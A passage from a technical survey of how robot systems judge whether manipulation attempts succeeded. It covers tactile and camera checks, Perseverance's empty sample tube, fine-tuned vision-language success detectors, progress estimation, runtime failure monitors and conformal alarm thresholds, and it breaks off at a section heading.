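| Peg insertion | Camera image | 93.8% | 99.0% |

For the cube, the two kinds of evidence differ by about one attempt. For the peg, using joint data missed a third of the false successes and rejected nearly a fifth of the real ones.

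Bedi calls the joint figures optimistic upper bounds, mainly because the signal behind them is tiny. In the first 100 time steps of the cube task, the average velocity feature was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The simulator is deterministic and Bedi added no sensor noise, so attempts within each group hardly varied and the classifier could use this small difference. On a real robot, noise in the joint measurements would hide it.

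The tasks also made the joint data more informative than usual. Bedi attributes the cube result to the load on the arm, which changes when a transfer goes wrong, so these were ordinary failures that a loose check had mislabeled. In the peg task, the scripted program knew the peg's true position and steered towards it, so the arm's path reflected how far Bedi had moved the peg, which correlated with failure. With a learned policy, the arm's path might not reflect this. The study covers only two tasks and one random seed.

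The camera figures are probably somewhat optimistic too, because the classifier found each object by its colour in a clean rendered image, without the poor lighting and clutter of a real workplace. Even so, the peg's final position is direct evidence of the outcome, whereas the arm's velocity is only indirect evidence.

### Adding touch

Touch sensors measure contact at the fingertips, where cameras often have no clear view. *CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines a touch-sensitive pad on each of a gripper's two fingers with a head camera and a wrist camera. The researchers tested how well their trained model could tell whether the pads were touching the grasped object. It was right 99.91% of the time from touch and 92.65% from the wrist camera, while a baseline that ignored the images and touch readings scored 81.37%. The comparison favours touch, because the researchers generated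 the correct answers automatically from the touch sensors' readings.

Contact alone does not settle whether a plug has gone into its socket. A plug that seats correctly meets strong resistance, and so does a plug that hits the panel beside the hole. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a separate detector that uses the recent history of force and motion. It is a small recurrent network, meaning that it carries information forward from earlier readings, with one output (a "head") for failure and another for recovery. During insertion it works as follows:

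1. The network takes in the forces and torques on both pads and the movement of the joints and gripper, and the failure head updates a failure score.
2. If the score stays above a threshold for a sustained interval, the detector confirms a failure and the system stores a snapshot of the interaction. A brief force peak or pause is not enough.
3. The policy receives the snapshot and an instruction to adjust, and pulls the plug back.
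4. The recovery head compares new readings with the snapshot. It looks for signs that the plug has moved back and the obstructing load has fallen while the gripper still holds the plug. These signs must persist, and the robot must have executed at least 32 corrective steps.
5. The policy returns to its normal instruction and tries the insertion again.

For whiteboard wiping, the detector instead confirms recovery when the eraser is again in effective contact with the board while it moves.

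On recorded insertions, the failure head caught 95.0% of failures, and the detector handled both the failure and the recovery correctly in 86.3% of failed attempts. The researchers derived the reference labels from rules, and these percentages do not measure false alarms, which would interrupt insertions that were going well.

On the physical robot, insertion succeeded in 10 of 20 trials (50%) without retries and 16 of 20 (80%) with up to five retries within the same three-minute limit. Wiping succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without retries and in all 20 with them. Retries probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for insertion are wide, at roughly 27% to 73% without retries and 56% to 94% with them. The experiment compared retries with no retries, so it does not show how much touch contributed to the detector.

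### The empty tube on Mars

In August 2021, NASA's Perseverance rover first tried to collect a sample of Martian rock. Its drill has a hollow bit with a sample tube inside, and a core of rock should slide into the tube as the bit cuts. The rover then moves the tube into its body, measures the volume of the contents, seals the tube and stores it. The whole process is autonomous, according to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover.

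On its first attempt to collect a sample, the Perseverance rover drilled a hole and sealed the tube, but the tube was empty. In NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, the engineer Louise Jandura recounts that the first data showed the drill had reached its full commanded depth of 7 cm, and a picture showed the hole with cuttings piled around it. About six hours later, more data and another picture confirmed that the rover had sealed and stored the tube. The team learned that the tube was empty only when the volume measurement and a picture of its inside arrived.

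Wei-Haas (2021) reports in *NASA's first Mars sample appears to have crumbled to bits* that, before NASA's Mars rover sealed a sample tube, an arm inside the rover pushed the tube against a volume sensor, which detected nothing inside. The team on Earth saw this result only after the rover had finished the sequence and sealed one of its 43 sample tubes with no rock in it.

The encouraging signals correctly showed that the drill had reached its depth, the hole was there and the seal had worked. But the goal was to get rock into the tube, and none of these signals showed whether it was there. The drill's measurements did not help either, because they looked the same as in tests on Earth, where the team had drilled more than 100 cores. Those tests had always left some rock in the tube, so the engineers had no example of what drilling looks like when the tube stays empty.

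The team then searched pictures of the ground for a dropped core and found none. They concluded from the depth of the hole and the material in it that the rock had crumbled into powder and small fragments, which the tube did not retain.

For the next attempt, on September 1, the team added a pause after drilling so that the rover could photograph the open end of the tube and engineers could check for a core before sending the commands to process the tube. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Successfully Cores Its First Rock* (2021) reports that the first pictures clearly showed a core. The rover then vibrated the drill bit and tube in five one-second bursts to clear loose material from the rim, which could also make the core slide further in. In the pictures taken afterwards, the light was too poor to show the inside of the tube.

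The team was confident that the core was still there but did not rely on the earlier pictures. It ordered new ones for when the sun would be at a better angle, with the volume probe as a fallback. A picture from September 4 confirmed that the core was there, according to NASA's *Confirmation of Montdenier Sample in Perseverance’s Drill*. The rover then processed the tube, and the volume measurement indicated a core about 6 cm long, as Jandura reports in NASA's *A Historic Moment*. Because of the extra check, a process that can finish within one Martian day took several. For the next sample, from the same rock, the team let the rover run the full sequence autonomously again.

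### When to look

The vibration step on Mars shows why the timing of a check matters as much as the choice of sensor. A picture taken before the robot's last movement cannot show whether that movement disturbed the result. A robot that places an object should therefore check the result after its gripper has let go, and preferably after its arm has moved out of the camera's view.

Gao and colleagues use the gripper to decide when to check a placement and cameras to decide whether it worked. Their program begins a check only when the gripper opens after holding something. It then waits 30 camera frames for an object placed on a flat surface to settle, or 40 for one dropped into a bin. This delay has to match the one in the detector's training data. For drops into the bin, a mismatch of only 20 frames substantially reduced performance, presumably because the images showed a stage that the detector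 had not been trained on.

To check some conditions, such as the mug task's limit on moving other objects, the robot also needs observations from before it moves. Yu and colleagues advise comparing the object, its support and its surroundings before and after each motion, and keeping the robot still during the second observation.

The most important check comes before any step that the robot cannot undo, such as sealing a tube or dropping a part into a closed container. A check afterward can only affect what the robot does next. In Gao and colleagues' bin task, the robot cannot take a cube back out, and if it wrongly judges that a drop failed, it adds one cube too many. Their program therefore accepts a drop into the bin when the estimated probability of success is as low as 0.05, but requires 0.5 for a placement on a flat surface, which the robot can repeat. When the researchers used the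 0.5 threshold for both, success on the bin task fell from 84% to 74%.

A check before an irreversible step protects the outcome only if the robot waits for the result before continuing. Perseverance measured the volume of its first sample before sealing the tube, but then sealed the tube without anyone having acted on the measurement.

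## Judging a finished attempt with a vision-language model

With a VLM, an engineer can describe the goal in words and change only the words when the task changes, instead of writing a new check. The procedure has four steps:

1. A program inserts the instruction into a fixed question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert the small gear?"
2. The program selects images of the attempt. These may be the last frame, several frames spread over the attempt or a short video, from one camera or more.
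3. The VLM receives the images in order, together with the question.
4. The program reads off a "yes" or "no", or turns the model's scores for the two words into a probability.

### SuccessVQA: from human labels to questions

SuccessVQA (short for "visual question answering") is the 2023 version of this procedure by Du and colleagues. Its training examples came from recordings in which people had marked whether an attempt succeeded and, if so, the frame where it first did. When the labelers disagreed, a majority vote decided the outcome and the median of the marked frames became the moment of success.

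A program then cut each recording into clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds, and kept one frame per second, leaving eight frames per clip. It paired each clip with the question and an answer, "yes" if the clip ended in a successful state and "no" otherwise. A recording of a robot inserting a gear might yield three clips with the answer "no" followed by two with "yes".

The researchers fine-tuned Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, on the clips. Fine-tuning continues a pretrained model's training on examples of one kind of task. The researchers adjusted the layers that process images and connect them to text, but left the language layers unchanged.

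Because the model judges each clip separately, the program needs a rule for merging the clip verdicts into one. Du and colleagues used two:

- If the goal is a state, such as a gear on its peg, the attempt succeeds when the verdict is "no" on the first clip and "yes" on the last. The condition on the first clip excludes attempts where the gear was in place before the robot moved.
- If the goal is a behaviour, one "yes" on any clip is enough, since later clips may no longer show it.

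The second rule gives the detector more chances to report a false success. If a detector wrongly answered "yes" on 5% of clips, and its errors were independent, it would accept about 23% of failed attempts that were five clips long.

The researchers tested whether a VLM works better under changed conditions than a conventional detector, using a real robot arm that inserted or removed gears of three sizes. Their robotics team had already built an image classifier for each of the six tasks, while the fine-tuned VLM handled all six. Neither the classifiers nor the VLM had been trained on the second camera or on the extra objects that the researchers put in the basket. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, so guessing scores 50%. Each figure is an average over the three gear sizes.

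| Condition | Inserting, purpose-built | Inserting, VLM | Removing, purpose-built | Removing, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 98.5% | 95.1% | 98.1% | 84.2% |
| New camera position | 60.7% | 90.2% | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| Extra objects in the basket | 81.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 83.6% |

The VLM's scores changed much less between conditions, but the purpose-built classifiers still did better on removal when the basket held extra objects. The researchers suspect the VLM was weak at removal because its training data contained five times as many insertions as removals. The figures for the familiar scene overstate how well both methods work, because that test included the training recordings.

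New tasks were harder than new camera positions. In a simulated house, the researchers tested instructions that were not in the training data, such as arranging objects in a square when the training tasks had used arcs and triangles. The VLM scored 59.3% and the purpose-built detector 49.9%, while agreement between human labelers is about 88%. On first-person videos of people doing everyday jobs, the VLM scored 99% on its training clips but 62% on new videos.

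This method also required a lot of human work. The gear data came from 101,789 demonstrations, each labeled for all six tasks. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo performed close to chance, so a developer could not skip that work in 2023.

### Manufacturing failures

A detector needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be unsafe. Researchers have therefore automatically generated failure examples from recorded successes.

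Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, generated failed attempts in simulation. Their program, FailGen, alters a demonstration's keyframes, the series of gripper poses it passes through. It can leave the gripper open when it should grasp, loosen the grip in transit, shift a pose, rotate it wrongly, omit a rotation, change the order of actions or direct the movement at the wrong object. The simulator's success checker helps to identify which changes make the task fail. Because each alteration is known, FailGen can also supply an explanation of the failure, for example that the gripper turned at the wrong roll angle.

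The researchers produced 49,000 pairs of images and questions from 79 tasks this way and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter VLM on them. The model's yes-or-no answers were all correct on failures that FailGen had made in a different simulator, and 64.3% were correct on recordings of a real robot. GPT-4o, a general model that received five worked examples in its prompt, scored 97.1% and 57.1% on the same tests. Most of the fine-tuned model's apparent skill was therefore specific to manufactured failures in simulation. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their model's explanations stay close to the seven failure types in its training data.

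Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, combined simulated failures with failures made from real recordings. No one can change what the arm did in an existing recording, and the researchers judged image-editing models too unreliable about physics to fake it. They changed the material around the recorded movement in two ways:

- They kept the images and changed the instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another.
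- They kept the instruction and replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

They also created extra examples of success by swapping the first and last images, which turns "open drawer" into "close drawer". The dataset has more than 36,000 examples, including some in which the model must judge a plan before the robot carries it out.

The researchers fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter VLM on different parts of the data to measure what each source contributed. They tested each version on three sets of real recordings not used in training. The first two columns show the average of its accuracy on attempts and its accuracy on plans, while RoboVQA contains only attempts.

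| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated failures only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on only one source made the model worse on some of the tests. Fine-tuning on both sources improved all three results, although part of that gain may come from the larger amount of data.

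Manufactured failures may be mislabelled, because an altered instruction can happen to describe what the robot did. If the program relies on a simulator's checker, any defects in the checker also enter the training data. The failures may also be too easy to recognise. When the first and last images are identical, a model can answer correctly just by matching them, whereas a real failed attempt usually leaves the arm or the object somewhere new. Guardian caught 96% of the test failures with no progress but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Overall, it recognised 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so about a quarter of failures would have been judged successes.

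Robots may also fail in ways the researchers did not think to imitate. To check for this, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks and sorted three of its failures on each task by type. The mix of types was similar to that in their dataset, but another policy on another robot might fail differently.

Training on one type of failure can help a detector catch others. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector only on simulated attempts paired with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" when the robot had lifted the red one. It caught 89% of the 400 failures in a test set that consisted mostly of missed grasps, dropped objects and similar control errors. The set contained no successful attempts, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

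### Fine-tuning or prompting a general model

The simplest option is to write a good prompt for an existing general VLM. This requires no training data, and the developer can switch to a newer model when one appears. General VLMs have improved since 2023, which makes prompting a stronger alternative to fine-tuning than it was. A smaller, cheaper model can still match or exceed the accuracy of a prompted one if it is fine-tuned on examples that resemble the robot's work.

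Grislain and colleagues trained their detector in a simulator, where it reached 90.6% accuracy with one camera, against 68.0% for Qwen2.5-VL, a general model more than twice its size. On real recordings, the detector scored 55.8%. After the researchers retrained part of it on 6,000 real examples, it scored 74.3% with two cameras, about level with the 75.4% that Qwen2.5-VL achieved without fine-tuning.

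An untuned model can also be biased towards answering "success" or "failure", and the bias may change with the setting. With one camera, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 92% of the successes in simulation but only 48% of those in the real recordings. A developer who tested it only in simulation would expect too many false successes but get too many false failures on the robot.

Such errors can cancel the benefit of having a detector. Pacaud and colleagues added detectors to a real robot that could replan and retry when one reported a failure. Over three tasks, the robot succeeded in 34 of 60 trials without a detector, 28 with an untuned VLM and 44 with Guardian. In a second set of trials, people moved or swapped objects while the robot worked, and it succeeded in 9 of 60 without a detector, 25 with the untuned VLM and 38 with Guardian. The untuned VLM helped when there were many failures to correct,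 but it apparently disrupted some attempts that were going well.

### RoboJev: ten frames and two tokens

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) provides a particularly clear test of fine-tuning because the tuned model and its untuned base received the same images and task descriptions. RoboJev takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and, where available, the final frame from each additional camera. The prompt defines success as completing the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished task counts as a failure.

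The model does not write out an answer. A language model produces text in units called tokens, and at each position it assigns every possible token a raw score. RoboJev's program reads the scores for two tokens at the answer position, *z*₀ for "false" and *z*₁ for "true", and calculates the probability of success as

*p* = exp((*z*₁ + *b*₁)/*T*) / [exp((*z*₀ + *b*₀)/*T*) + exp((*z*₁ + *b*₁)/*T*)].

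Chen fitted the constants on separate validation recordings. The offsets *b*₀ and *b*₁ are practically zero. The temperature *T* is 0.9, which moves probabilities slightly away from 50%. *p* is 0.50 when the two scores are equal and about 0.90 when "true" scores 2 points higher. One pass through the model takes about 0.26 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics chip. At Chen's assumed rental price, 1,000 verdicts cost about $0.19.

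RoboJev starts from JEV-27B-VL, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Chen froze its image encoder and trained only a small adapter on the language part. The adapter stores a correction to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension is 32. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix then requires training 320,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

The 52,598 training records include real policy failures, demonstrations and simulated attempts. Other AI models labelled 10,216 of them. Chen kept a label only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed on it with high confidence, and dropped it if Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the recording and contradicted them. This filter removes many mistakes made by a single model, but not mistakes that the models share. Chen also made artificial failures by cutting successes short or changing their instructions, as is done for RoboReward,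 a model that scores robot attempts. Chen gave these artificial failures less weight in training because a shortened attempt may still satisfy a simple instruction.

To limit how much general ability the model lost during adaptation, Chen added a penalty that grew as the adapted model's predictions moved away from the base model's. The penalty applied to most of the research recordings. A version trained without it did worse on unfamiliar robots, though Chen trained each version only once.

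Chen reports balanced accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1.0 to a perfect ranking. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold at which a probability becomes a "yes", which Chen set at 0.5.

| Test recordings | Attempts | Balanced accuracy, RoboJev | Balanced accuracy, base | AUROC, RoboJev | AUROC, base |
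|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar robot (SO-101), all eight tasks | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Familiar robot, only the two tasks left out of its training data | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| Unseen laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 0.890 | 0.900 |

On the familiar robot, fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 11). On the two left-out tasks, the gain came from a single attempt. On unseen laboratories and robots, there was no gain, and AUROC fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The adapter seems mainly to have taught the model what success looks like in one set of tasks and surroundings. The result on the familiar robot is somewhat favourable to RoboJev, because the test recordings come from the same physical environment as some of the training data, and Chen had looked at the test sets during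 development.

RoboJev's probabilities were also less accurate on unseen robots. They differed from the actual success rate by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar robot and about 15 points on the unseen ones, where the model often scored successful attempts too low. A developer could probably recover some accuracy by labeling a sample of attempts from their own robot and choosing a new threshold. This would not change how the model ranks attempts, though, and an AUROC of 0.890 means that a failure scores higher than a success in 11% of comparisons between the two.

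Chen also tested large commercial models, giving them only four frames from the main camera. On the unseen robots, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 79.1% balanced accuracy and GPT-6 Astra 77.8%, about the same as RoboJev. Both scored 96.3% on the two left-out tasks, higher than RoboJev with ten frames. The comparisons are imperfect because the inputs differ, but the commercial models were not clearly behind despite receiving fewer images. A developer with a new robot should therefore probably test a general model first, and fine-tune once there are enough labeled attempts from that robot or if the cost per verdict matters.

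### Frames, cameras and explanations

The final frame alone takes the least compute to judge and may be enough for a goal such as a gear on its peg, but not for a goal that depends on what happened earlier. When RoboJev received only the final frame from each camera, its AUROC on unseen robots fell from 0.890 to 0.776. Going from four frames to ten raised the base model's AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.900, and the prompt's wording changed at the same time. Ten frames can still miss a brief event such as a spill. Hansen and Xu report that Google DeepMind's newer Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects success and failure from raw video feeds, partly to catch failures while the robot is still moving.

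The value of a second or third camera depends on the scene and on how the program presents the images. Pacaud and colleagues found that using several cameras instead of one raised accuracy on attempts from 72% to 83% when they gave the model each image separately. When they tiled the images into one large picture, as AHA and I-FailSense do, accuracy rose only from 69% to 74%. They attribute the smaller gain to visual clutter. Grislain and colleagues found that adding a wrist camera lowered accuracy slightly in a tidy simulator, from 90.6% to 88.2%, but raised it from 71.0% to 74.3% on real recordings, where backgrounds were busier and viewpoints less stable.

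Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the model from the pen-holder demonstration, combines camera streams from different viewpoints and over time. Google DeepMind based it on Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model, and added training data on reasoning about physical scenes. Graesser and Xu report that it detects success better than both Gemini 3.0 Flash and its predecessor, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. Their single-view and multi-view tests used different examples, so comparing the two scores does not show how much the extra cameras help. According to its model card, users should not rely on it for safety-critical work.

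Extra views help only if one of them shows the outcome. Chen asked a person to label 200 recordings that hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly, and the person found 65 too unclear to call a success or a failure. RoboJev judged 126 of the other 135 correctly, but this result doesn't cover the 65 unclear recordings.

The last choice is whether the model should explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Pacaud and colleagues trained one version of their model to give only the answer and another to describe the images and reason about them first. The explanations raised accuracy on attempts from 80% to 83%, but increased the time per verdict from 0.68 to 4.3 seconds. A third version, trained with explanations but used to give only answers, reached 81% without the extra delay.

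The orchestrator can use an explanation to decide what to change in the next attempt, and a developer can use it to find where the verdict went wrong. A human annotator read 300 of Guardian's explanations and found that the final answer always matched the reasoning before it. When the answer was wrong, the first error was a false description of the images in 68% to 93% of cases, depending on the test set. The FailBench example, in which an empty bowl was described as holding an apple, is the same kind of mistake. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right, unless a person or another sensor checks the description against the scene.

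## Tracking progress and failure while the robot is still working

A detector that runs only after an attempt ends can correctly identify a failure but be too late to prevent it. If a robot pours coffee past the rim of a cup, for example, the detector can only confirm the spill. A slipping grasp leaves more time to react, but a policy that doesn't detect the slip may continue with the task. In simulated tests in *SAFE* (2025), two VLAs missed their grasp and went on to the placing movement with nothing in the gripper. Undetected failures can waste more time in long tasks. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated household robot that has to cook two hot dogs, which takes about 9,700 time steps when it goes well. In one attempt, the robot failed near the start, when it didn't grasp the first hot dog.

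Some methods estimate from video how far a task has progressed, while others monitor the policy for signs of failure. Both produce a score while the arm is still moving, without relying on the policy to signal that it has finished.

### Progress bands and timestamps

Gemini Robotics ER 2, the orchestrator that Google DeepMind released in July 2026, can do two video tasks. Google's developer guide, *Video understanding*, gives a sample prompt for each.

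In progress classification, the model receives a video and classifies how complete the task is at the final frame into one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. Hansen and Xu report that it chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. They do not report how far off the wrong answers were. An orchestrator could end a step early if the model mistook 40–60% for 80–100%, while mistaking 20–40% for 40–60% would rarely matter.

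In moment finding, the model gives the time in seconds when an event happened, such as a cup becoming full, or reports that the event never happened. Its accuracy was 91.3%, and its times were off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

Suppose a robot pours 30 ml a second into a cup that holds 300 ml, so the cup is full after ten seconds. Each progress band covers two seconds of pouring. The top band starts at 240 ml, so even with a correct answer of 80–100%, the robot can't tell whether to stop now or in two seconds. If it aims for the brim and stops late by the average timing error of 0.96 seconds, it spills about 29 ml. If it aims for 250 ml, it has 50 ml to spare, or about 1.7 seconds, which covers the average error but perhaps not the largest ones. Pouring at 10 ml a second would reduce the average error to about 10 ml. Stopping too early is also better than stopping too late, because the robot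 can add more coffee but can't take back what it has spilled.

Timing a live pour is probably harder than these figures suggest. In Google's example, the model receives a complete video, which may include frames from after the event, while a pouring robot has only the frames so far. Any delay in the model's answer also adds to the error. A scale under the cup would give a more direct signal to stop, and the video could be used to catch spills.

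### Estimating progress with a general VLM

A developer can also get a progress estimate from a VLM that has had no robot training, but the estimate depends heavily on how the VLM is prompted. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that VLMs given the frames in order tend to return steadily rising percentages, whatever the robot is doing. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), therefore keeps the first of 30 frames as a reference point and shuffles the rest. The VLM gives each frame a completion percentage, and putting the frames back in order produces a progress curve. The prompt, reprinted in *ROVER* (2025), includes a warning that the robot may have moved further from its goal and allows negative percentages for that case.

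GVL works much better with large commercial models than with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models understand the videos but are bad at expressing progress as a number. Their method reads a probability instead, much as RoboJev does for finished attempts, and repeats the reading as the video grows:

1. A program takes the video from the start of the attempt up to time *t*.
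2. It adds a statement that the video shows a robot completing the task, and asks whether the statement is true.
3. It reads the probability that the VLM assigns to the token "True" and takes the logarithm: *r*ₜ = log *p*("True" | video up to *t*, instruction).
4. It repeats this at evenly spaced times, which gives a curve.
5. To draw the curve on a scale from 0 to 1, it subtracts the lowest score in the attempt and divides by the range between lowest and highest.

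If the probability of "True" is 0.01 at the start, 0.05 halfway and 0.40 at the end, the raw scores are −4.6, −3.0 and −0.9, and the rescaled scores are 0, 0.44 and 1. Rescaling requires scores from the whole attempt, so a robot that is still working can only use the raw score. Rescaling can also hide a failure, because an attempt in which the VLM's probability of "True" rises only from 0.001 to 0.01 still ends at 1.

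The researchers tested the method on 497 successful recordings of 113 real-robot tasks. They measured the rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, where 1 means the score rose at every step. With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward reached 0.94 and GVL 0.32. Robometer, a model trained to score robot attempts, reached 0.86. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, on another collection of recordings, GVL did better than TOPReward (0.57 against 0.43), possibly because Google's interface imposes a chat format that disturbs the probabilities.

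Successful demonstrations nearly always move forward, so an estimate that simply rose with time would score a perfect 1 on this measure. The researchers therefore also paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average raw score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%, so the score does depend on the task. They also built a success score from the same kind of probabilities and tested it on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.97 with a larger one. Because that score uses the complete video, the result doesn't show how early the method would detect a failure. The researchers also expect noisy estimates for small objects and precise alignment, where the VLM may not distinguish almost done from done.

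### Reading the policy's internal activations

A VLA computes a long list of numbers, its internal activations, between receiving an image and producing a movement. *SAFE* plotted these activations for a VLA working on ten simulated tasks. During failing attempts, the activations gathered in one region of the plot, even though the tasks differed. In one attempt, they entered that region when the robot dropped a pot.

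SAFE trains a small network to recognise such activations. Its training data are successful and failed attempts with one label for the whole attempt, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. At each step *t*, the network *g* takes the activations *e*ₜ from the VLA's last layer. In the simpler of two versions, the failure score is a running total,

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ)),

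where σ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes the total up in failed attempts and down in successful ones. The other version uses a recurrent network.

The researchers held some tasks out of training to test the monitor on new ones. Over four combinations of VLA and simulated benchmark, the simpler version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the held-out tasks (range 0.73 to 0.85), compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Measures of the VLA's confidence in its own output did much worse, at 0.54 to 0.62, so a VLA can apparently be confident while it fails. SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step because the VLA has already computed the activations. On a physical robot, it raised alarms after an object slipped from the gripper and after the policy froze.

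With an AUC of 0.78, SAFE ranks 22% of success–failure pairs in the wrong order. That may be good enough to trigger a closer look, but it is a weak basis for abandoning a task.

### Combining action consistency with video

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built an earlier monitor, Sentinel, on the idea that policies fail in two ways. They can become erratic, or they can steadily do the wrong thing, such as placing an object in the wrong spot. Measuring steadiness won't detect the second kind of failure.

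To catch erratic behaviour, Sentinel compares consecutive plans. Many policies plan a series of movements, execute the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, something may be wrong. A single pair of plans can differ by chance, so Sentinel samples many plans at each step and measures the distance between consecutive sets. It adds up these distances over the attempt and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

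To detect calm failures, a VLM receives the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and answers "ok" or "failure". It needs the video, because in one simulated task GPT-4o flagged every successful attempt as a failure when it received only a single image.

The researchers tested both parts on a real robot that pushes a chair, with ten successful and ten failed attempts.

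| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o on video | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Twenty attempts are too few to rank the three, but the simulated tests support the combination. Most failures in those tests were of the calm kind. Action consistency alone caught 44% of the failures, while the combination caught 93% and raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer in 2024, which was too slow to prevent a spill.

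The consistency test also suits some policies better than others. Sentinel's policies were relatively small, so sampling many plans from them takes little compute. In the *SAFE* experiments, drawing ten plans instead of one made one VLA 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower. With ten samples, the test scored an AUROC of 0.85 on held-out tasks for one VLA and 0.48, no better than guessing, for another. The original method used 256 samples, so more samples might have improved the results, but drawing that many would be too slow for most robots.

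### Monitors that need no failures

SAFE needs failed attempts for training, and even a simple task can go wrong in many ways. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways a single policy failed to put a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed on the peg at various tilts, or never left the table.

FAIL-Detect is a monitor that learns only from successful attempts and treats unfamiliar situations as possible failures. In its best version, a network learns to convert observations from successful attempts into vectors of random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Familiar observations become vectors close to the centre of the distribution, while unfamiliar ones tend to land far from it, so the monitor uses the vector's squared length as the failure score.

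Treating an unfamiliar situation as a sign of failure can cause false alarms, because the robot may still succeed. Xu and colleagues had a robot fold a towel that started out crumpled, with a spatula beside it. Neither condition was in the training data, and the robot usually failed, but it could still succeed. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of a box that a robot had to close, three monitors based on how familiar the scene looked raised an alarm in every successful attempt.

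FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), tries to separate the two cases. It also learns without examples of failure, but it combines two signs, a series of unfamiliar observations and high uncertainty about the next movements. In the researchers' tests, it predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods. They tested only policies trained for a single task, so FIPER's value for VLAs is unknown.

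### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these monitors produces a score, and the developer has to choose a threshold above which the robot stops. A common method is conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful attempts kept out of training.

Suppose a developer runs nine successful attempts and notes the highest failure score in each. In order, they are

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.46, 0.61.

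The developer accepts false alarms in at most 20% of successful attempts, a limit usually written α = 0.20. With *n* attempts, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here *n* = 9, so the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.46, so the robot raises an alarm when its score exceeds 0.46.

If the next successful attempt is like the nine before it, its peak is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten. It exceeds 0.46 only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

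A stricter limit on false alarms requires more attempts. With α = 0.10, the threshold moves to 0.61. With α = 0.05, the formula gives the tenth of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the developer needs at least 19 attempts. Agia and colleagues had ten successful attempts for calibration on their real robot. Even a threshold set at the highest of ten scores limits false alarms only to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

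The limit applies only to false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it, but would miss most failures. Raising α lowers the threshold, so the robot catches more failures, and catches them sooner, but also interrupts more attempts that were going well.

A single threshold also ignores that some moments are normally riskier than others. SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Foresight therefore let it vary over time. Zhang and colleagues calculate, for each time step, the average score μₜ of the successful calibration attempts and a measure of their spread σₜ. For each attempt *i* they find its largest deviation from the average,

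*R*ᵢ = max over *t* of (*s*ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ.

They choose *q* so that a share 1 − α of these deviations fall below it, and set the threshold at δₜ = μₜ + *q*σₜ. For example, with *q* = 3, the threshold is 0.35 in a quiet phase with an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.05, and 0.70 during a grasp with an average of 0.40 and a spread of 0.10.

### When conditions change

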